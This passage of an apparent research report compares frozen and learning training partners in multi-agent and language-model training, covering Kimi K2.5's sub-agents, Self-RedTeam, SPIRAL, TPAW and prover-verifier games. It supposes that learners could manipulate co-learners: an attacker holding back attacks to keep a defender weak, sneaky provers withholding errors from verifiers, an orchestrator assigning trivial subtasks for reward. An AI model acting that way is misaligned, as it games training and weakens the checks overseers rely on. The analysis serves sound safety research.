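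Vinyals and colleagues found a similar tension between current skill and memory when they compared self-play, past opponents and a mixture of the two in a simplified version of AlphaStar's training. Self-play produced a high overall rating but more forgetting, seen in poor results against some of the agent's own earlier versions. Training only against past opponents reduced forgetting but gave a lower rating. The mixture did well on both measures. Adding exploiters to the league raised the main agents' rating further and made the league as a whole harder to exploit.

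### Frozen partners in cooperative games

Two copies of an agent that share a goal can overfit to each other, even though they have no reason to cycle through strategies. They may settle on a convention that a new partner does not know, such as always passing objects at one end of a counter.

In 2021, Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*. They first trained a set of partners by self-play, each from a different random starting point, and saved checkpoints from early, middle and late in training. They then froze the checkpoints and trained a new agent to work with them. The early checkpoints gave the agent practice with unskilled partners, and the agent performed worse without them.

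The researchers tested the agent in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. With unfamiliar partners, artificial and human, it scored higher than agents trained through self-play, through ordinary population training, or with imitations of human players. Human participants also preferred it as a partner.

This method completely closes the cross-episode channel, because the partners finish training before the agent starts and the pool never includes the agent's own past policies. Unlike a single frozen opponent, the partners are varied enough to train a capable agent. The main drawback is the computing needed to train all the partners first.

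Training with varied partners may not be the only way to get this benefit. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues reported that training with a single partner across many generated environments also taught agents to work with strangers. Their agents worked better with people than agents trained by competing methods did. As with the entropy bonus in competitive games, a developer could use this approach to improve an agent while leaving its training partner live.

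### The price of each practice

The table shows the effect on agent quality in the comparisons above. The baseline is training against the latest copy, unless the table lists another.

| Practice | Effect on the agent | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent opponent | Much worse against new opponents | None |
| Pool with many recent or difficult opponents | Usually better, sometimes no clear change | Storage and memory, plus evaluation games for some versions |
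| Uniform draw from the whole history | Better in sumo, but worse than a shorter window for the humanoid | Games against opponents too weak to be useful |
| PSRO | Worse than policy-gradient self-play at a fixed budget | A round of training for each new policy, plus games between pool members |
| Three learners instead of one | Better for the humanoid, little change for the ant | About three times the training |
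| League with exploiters | Better than main agents alone in StarCraft II | Training for the exploiters |
| Partners trained and frozen in advance | Better with new partners in Overcooked | Training for every partner |

Most of the opponent pools that improved competitive agents would do little to limit an agent's influence. In the fighting game, four in five games were against a live copy. The drones faced only frozen opponents, but half their episodes were against the latest one, which would later train against them. AlphaStar agents that trained only against past opponents had a lower rating, which suggests that a designer who reduced the share of recent opponents to limit influence might lose some of the improvement.

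The closest competitive equivalent of Fictitious Co-Play would be to train an agent against checkpoints from other training runs. The agent could not influence these opponents, and they would be more varied than a single snapshot. But a competitive agent may eventually beat every opponent in a fixed pool and then learn little more from playing them. The designer would then need to train stronger opponents separately, without letting them learn from the agent.

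## Frozen and past partners in the training of language models

When a language model trains with other language models as its helpers, opponents or judges, the developer has to decide which models learn. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, trains one model and freezes its helpers. Researchers working on safety training and on reasoning have found that a permanently frozen opponent makes the trained model worse. Others compromise by using past checkpoints or training the models in alternating rounds.

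### Kimi K2.5's frozen sub-agents

*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes Agent Swarm, a system in which an *orchestrator* divides a task into parts and creates *sub-agents* to work on them in parallel. All are language models, but this stage of training updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run from fixed checkpoints saved partway through the training of an earlier policy. Training treats their reports as observations from the orchestrator's environment.

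Moonshot says it chose this design because training everything together is unstable and because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result. Sub-agents can do poor work on a task that succeeds or good work on one that fails. For example, suppose a task succeeds only if all 20 sub-agents do their parts correctly, and each does so 95% of the time, independently of the others. The task then fails 64% of the time, but when it fails, on average more than 18 of the 20 have done their parts correctly. Training every sub-agent on the shared outcome would penalise all 20.

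The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r=r_{\text{perf}}+\lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} .$$

The first reward scores the final result. The second rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because it may otherwise settle into doing all the work itself. The third rewards the orchestrator when sub-agents finish their subtasks, because it could otherwise collect the second reward by creating many sub-agents with nothing useful to do. The weights on the second and third rewards, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, fall to zero during training, so the final policy optimises only the result.

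Freezing leaves the orchestrator with a lot of influence within an episode, because it decides what each sub-agent works on. For instance, while $\lambda_2$ is above zero, the orchestrator could earn reward by assigning trivially easy subtasks.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, K2.5 scored 78.4% with the swarm and 60.6% as a single agent. On WideSearch, which requires gathering information from many sources, it scored 79.0% with the swarm and 72.7% as a single agent. But a single agent that discarded old material when its memory filled up scored 74.9% on BrowseComp, so much of the swarm's gain on that test may come from better use of limited memory. These comparisons also can't show how much freezing the sub-agents hurts performance, because none includes sub-agents that learn.

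That drawback could be substantial. A survey by Zhang (2026), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, calls training only the orchestrator the cheapest and most common arrangement, but notes that it cannot improve the sub-agents' skills. Training all the agents together can improve those skills. According to the survey, a method called Dr. MAS makes joint training more stable by normalising each agent's learning signal separately. A developer may therefore be able to get stability without freezing any agents, as with the entropy bonus in competitive games.

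### Whether Moonshot refreshes the sub-agents

The orchestrator might regain some influence over the sub-agents if they were periodically replaced by newer checkpoints. Zhang labels Kimi's training "frozen-then-joint", which would mean that the sub-agents eventually learn alongside the orchestrator. However, *Kimi K2.5* describes no joint stage and presents the avoidance of joint training as deliberate. The only change it describes is that the orchestrator trains first with small sub-agents, to save compute, and then with larger ones.

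Moonshot's help pages also describe a permanent freeze. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* compares the orchestrator to a football coach and the sub-agents to players who keep their original abilities throughout training. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* describes the same design for the next version, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* names the same training method for the later K3 Swarm. The sub-agents therefore seem more likely to stay frozen throughout than to be trained jointly with the orchestrator at a later stage, although Zhang points out that the full training recipe is not public.

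Switching to larger sub-agents would let the orchestrator influence later episodes again only if the larger models had learned from its earlier behaviour. That influence would be undiluted, because the new checkpoint would replace the old one in every episode instead of joining a pool. K2.5's training would still do little to encourage the orchestrator to exploit this influence, because it compares each attempt at a problem with the average of several attempts at the same problem, so an attempt earns no credit for its effect on future sub-agents. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, the incentive would be present but hidden.

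If Moonshot did let the sub-agents learn, their number would do little to limit the orchestrator's influence over them. Zhang reports swarms of up to 100 sub-agents for K2.5, but if these shared one set of weights, they would be a single co-learner, and the orchestrator would assign every task that co-learner learned from.

### Frozen models that judge a learning helper

Other systems freeze the main model and train its helper. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, describes a search agent that learns to find documents for a frozen main model. The search agent's reward is the main model's accuracy with those documents minus its accuracy with documents from a basic search. The survey reports that training a helper this way can take far less data than training the main model to search.

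The main model is frozen, so the search agent cannot influence its learning. The agent may still overfit by learning to find documents that suit that particular model. A second system in the survey switches to a stronger frozen model as the judge partway through training, and from then on rewards its search agent only if that model can answer correctly from the documents.

Not all systems of cooperating agents freeze partners during training. *s³* (2026) trains teams of agents that send one another messages and share a team reward. The shared reward removes most of the conflict of interest between teammates, but each agent's behaviour can still affect how its teammates learn.

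### Attackers and defenders that learn together

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) argues against frozen opponents in safety training. Its method, Self-RedTeam, trains one language model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites a harmful or harmless request, the defender responds, and a separate model judges the exchange. The defender earns reward for avoiding harmful responses, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and the attacker receives the opposite reward. The harmless requests prevent the defender from winning by refusing everything.

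For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker against a defender that never changed, and a defender on a fixed set of attacks.

The attacker trained through self-play produced attacks that were 17.8% more diverse in meaning than those of the attacker trained against a fixed defender. Of the 35 tactics the researchers looked for, the attacker with the fixed defender relied on a single one in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% in self-play. A fixed defender never learns to resist the first tactic that works, so training doesn't push the attacker to find another. This is the same kind of overfitting as always playing paper against an opponent that slightly favours rock. The attacker with the fixed defender also increasingly failed at part of its task, and by the end of training only about 60% of its rewritten requests kept the original's harmful or harmless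 intent.

However, a live opponent was not enough to produce varied attacks. In the standard version of Self-RedTeam, each role reasons privately before it writes. Without this step, self-play produced less diverse attacks than any other setup tested, including the attacker with a fixed opponent.

The next table compares defenders based on Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Both trained versions also received some ordinary fine-tuning to preserve their conversational ability. The first four rows show how often each model gave a harmful response to an adversarial prompt, so lower is better. In the last two rows, higher is better.

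| Test | Original model | Trained on fixed attacks | Trained by self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 16.9% | 12.2% | 8.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| HarmBench | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| DAN | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Answers harmless requests that look suspicious | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |
| Win rate for general helpfulness | 36.9% | 35.5% | 38.1% |

Liu, Jiang and colleagues report that self-play improved safety by about 17% on average compared with training on fixed attacks. The defender trained on fixed attacks quickly became almost perfect against them, but did less well against attacks from other sources. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer to train, but with the additional fine-tuning, the two methods took about the same time.

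More varied attacks probably do not fully explain the better defence. Self-play without private reasoning or the additional fine-tuning produced the least varied attacks, yet its defender gave harmful responses to 30.8% of the WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 51.4% after training on fixed attacks. Targeting the defender's current weaknesses may matter more than variety.

Self-RedTeam depends on co-learners influencing each other. The defender learns to resist successful attacks, which pushes the attacker to find new ones. This makes the attacker's later episodes harder, so it is not opponent shaping. An attacker that looked ahead might hold back its best attacks to keep the defender weak. Self-RedTeam credits each role only for the current exchange, which should hide that incentive. The two roles also share all their weights, so training in one role can change behaviour in the other directly.

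The researchers offer a theoretical argument for letting both sides learn. At a Nash equilibrium of their game, the defender responds safely to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. They assume that refusing always earns a reward of exactly zero. If some prompt led to a negative reward for the defender, the attacker would choose it, and the defender could then do better by refusing, so this would not be an equilibrium.

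They conclude that fixing either side removes the guarantee. That is true if the opponent is fixed permanently, but Robinson's theorem suggests that training against a growing pool of past opponents could also lead to an equilibrium. Neither comparison with a fixed side used such a pool, so the results do not show whether past attackers would have worked as well as a live one.

### Fixed opponents in language games

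In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models by self-play on three games (tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game), then tested them on mathematics and other academic questions. Self-play on all three raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, from 34.0% to 44.5% across eight tests.

The researchers also trained models against three fixed opponents, one that moved at random and two existing language models (Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite). Training against the random opponent collapsed. Against the two language models, the learner improved at first but levelled off once it had found ways to exploit them, and it gained less on the academic tests than with self-play.

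| Training step | Learner's win rate against fixed Gemini opponent | Self-play agent's win rate against itself 16 steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

Liu, Yu and colleagues take the steady results on the right as a sign that self-play kept challenging the agent. But an agent that had stopped improving would also win about half its games against a nearly identical copy. The academic tests are better evidence because neither kind of training included their questions.

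Two other differences may have helped self-play. The model learns from both players' moves in self-play, but only from its own when it plays a fixed opponent. A fixed opponent can also be too strong at first. The learner had won no games against Gemini by step 16, and an agent that nearly always loses learns little about which of its moves were better.

SPIRAL gets its stability from the way it scores moves, not from past opponents. One network has to learn two roles with opposite rewards, and one role may have an advantage, such as moving first. The method keeps a running average $b$ of the reward for each role in each game, and trains on

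$$A=R-b ,$$

where $R$ is the reward from the current game. When the researchers removed these averages, the model gradually stopped reasoning before it moved, and its score on general reasoning fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%. This is a further case in which developers stabilised training while leaving the opponent live.

### The three most recent checkpoints as opponents

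*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a small pool of the model's own past versions. Its method, TPAW, starts from prompts with target answers, which it treats as human-written. In each iteration, the current model answers every prompt. Training then teaches the next model to favour the target answers over those generated by the three most recent checkpoints. The researchers use several checkpoints because they expect a longer history to reduce instability and the build-up of errors.

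The checkpoints also serve as points of comparison. For checkpoint $j$, an answer $y$ to prompt $x$ receives the score

$$P_j(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_j}(y\mid x)} ,$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The score is positive if the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, gives the answer a higher probability than the checkpoint $\pi_{\theta_j}$ did. Training widens the gap between the scores of target and generated answers. For each example, it puts the most weight on the checkpoint for which that gap is smallest, much as prioritised sampling favours opponents that the agent has trouble beating.

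Li and colleagues report that TPAW outperforms earlier methods across several models and benchmarks. However, TPAW also gives extra weight to target answers that the model has become less likely to produce, so the gains do not all come from past opponents. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the first iteration of TPAW averaged 57.27 on one group of benchmarks, compared with 57.13 for SPIN, an earlier self-play method. The starting model is the only past checkpoint at that stage, so this small lead cannot come from the longer history.

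A window of three checkpoints dilutes an agent's influence only slightly. In the earlier example, where an agent gives up 1 point to alter a checkpoint, its net return at a discount of 0.9 is +1.44 with this window, compared with +1.70 in live training. A model that looked ahead could make later iterations easier by writing answers that were easy to distinguish from the targets. TPAW does not reward this, because each iteration only reduces the error on answers the system has already stored.

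### Provers and verifiers that take turns

An earlier OpenAI method, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner and Chen, 2024), trains language models in rounds to write solutions that are easy to check. Small *verifiers* learn to predict whether a solution to a grade-school mathematics problem is correct. "Helpful" *provers* learn to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers learn to write incorrect ones that fool it.

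As the rounds went on, the helpful provers became more accurate and the verifiers became harder to fool. People also got better at checking the helpful provers' solutions and worse at checking the sneaky provers'.

If each new verifier learns from the solutions of earlier provers, freezing the verifier while a prover trains only delays the prover's influence. A sneaky prover that looked ahead could withhold its most effective errors so that the next verifier would not learn to catch them. A prover rewarded only for fooling the current verifier has no reason to do this.

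This kind of training can reduce accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the earlier method reached 60% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. The newer method avoids this loss by splitting the prover's job between two models, one that learns to solve problems and one that learns to rewrite the solutions so that a verifier can check them. The loss therefore seems to come from training a single model to be both correct and easy to check, and is weak evidence about whether taking turns reduces accuracy.

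### Testing for influence in these systems

None of the comparisons above measures whether a model learned to influence a co-learner for its own later benefit. The table shows where such influence would be possible.

| System | What is frozen | For how long | What still learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Sub-agents | Apparently throughout, apart from the switch to larger models | Orchestrator |
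| Search agents in *Adaptation of Agentic AI* | Main model that judges the documents | Throughout, or until a stronger model replaces it | Search agent |
| Self-RedTeam | Nothing | – | One model, in both roles |
| Self-RedTeam's comparisons | The defender, or the set of attacks | Throughout | The other role |
| SPIRAL | Nothing | – | One model, on both sides |
| SPIRAL's comparisons | Opponent | Throughout | The agent |
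| TPAW | Three most recent checkpoints | Three iterations each | Current model |
| Prover-verifier training | The side that is not training | One round | Provers and verifiers, in turn |

Self-RedTeam would be a good place to start because its benefits seem to depend on a changing opponent. Researchers could adapt the replayed condition described earlier by training a new attacker against a sequence of defenders saved during another run. If the new attacker's attacks were as varied as those from self-play, developers could get the benefit of a changing opponent without giving the attacker any influence over that opponent. If they were much less varied, the benefit would depend on the defender responding to that particular attacker.

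For a system like Kimi's, the equivalent test would deliberately refresh the sub-agents. One orchestrator would receive new sub-agents trained on its own episodes, and a second would receive sub-agents trained on another orchestrator's episodes. Researchers would have to reward both orchestrators over several refreshes to see whether the first learns to exploit its influence.
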